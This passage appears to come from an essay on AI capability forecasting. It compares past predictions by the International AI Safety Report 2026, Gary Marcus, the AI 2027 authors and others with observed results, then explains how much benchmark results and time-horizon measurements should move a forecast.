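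The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, projected that AI would complete tasks of several hours with 80% success by 2027 if task length kept doubling every seven months. Mythos reached that level early. The report also cites experts who gave a 50% chance that models would reach 75% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, so models have very likely passed 75% on the easier problems too.

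Claims of a barrier have a more mixed record. In October 2025, Marcus (2025) listed the disappointing release of GPT-5 among signs that the approach was failing. If he meant that progress was about to stall, he was wrong, since METR's 50% horizon more than quadrupled within eight months of GPT-5. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, Marcus (2026) accepted reports that Astra was a real advance and said the key question was how robust its abilities were. But he had also written in 2025 that "anyone expecting the current paradigm to be close to AGI is delusional". No later result has refuted that, partly because there is no agreed test for AGI. Developers also moved to reasoning training and tools, so they never tested how far scaling alone would go.

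On the other side, *AI 2027*, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has run behind schedule. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The group now estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, later than in the scenario but much sooner than most forecasters expect. The scenario also had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the group says doesn't appear to have happened. FutureSearch, which worked on the original forecast, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as its co-authors expected. The disagreement can't be settled until such a coder arrives or the later dates pass.

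The most important predictions are still untested, including Karpathy's ten-year timeline, LeCun's claim that large language models are a dead end, and the forecast of an Automated Coder by 2028. Marcus made a prediction in May that is easier to check. He guessed that Mythos would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online freelance jobs an AI system can complete. A low score would support his view that success in software doesn't carry over to other work.

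### What should change a forecast

How far a result should move a forecast depends on how much more likely the result is under one assumption than under another. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that language models have a limit tools can't bypass. The chance of a collapse like the one in the Apple study might be 95% if models have such a limit and 80% if they only make occasional slips. Seeing the collapse should then raise the forecaster's 30% to about 34%. These numbers are illustrative, but any similar pair of probabilities for the collapse would also give a small change.

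A saturated benchmark is similarly weak evidence that models reason generally. Very high scores on ARC-AGI-3 could mean that models have become general reasoners, or that they have improved only on problems with clear rules and automatic scoring. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that ARC Prize itself says Astra's result doesn't prove AGI, because the environments are closed and rule-bound.

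More useful observations would be ones that the competing assumptions predict differently.

| What to measure | Should push dates later | Should bring dates closer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, on tasks of 100 hours or more | No growth for a year while spending on training rises | Growth continues at the recent rate |
| 95% and 99% horizons | They stay short while the 50% horizon grows | They grow at the same rate |
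| Error rate per move, unaided, as a puzzle gets larger | It rises with puzzle size in each new model | It stays constant over a widening range of sizes |
| Professional work that no program can mark | Results barely improve while programming does | Results follow programming after a short delay |
| Engineers' speed in controlled trials | Uplift stays close to 1 | Uplift reaches several times and keeps growing |

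At a doubling time of four months, the horizon should grow eightfold in a year, so a year without growth would be strong evidence. Spending matters because a stall during a funding shortage would support Ord's kind of explanation more than LeCun's. The results on work that software cannot grade would affect forecasts of AGI more than forecasts of automated coding.

Forecasters might still disagree about what comes next even if AI systems reached a one-month horizon. In a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimates rose to 18% if AI systems outperformed people on month-long research projects. That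 must be the superforecasters' figure, since the experts were already at 20%. Their estimate would therefore more than double, but they would still think such an acceleration unlikely.
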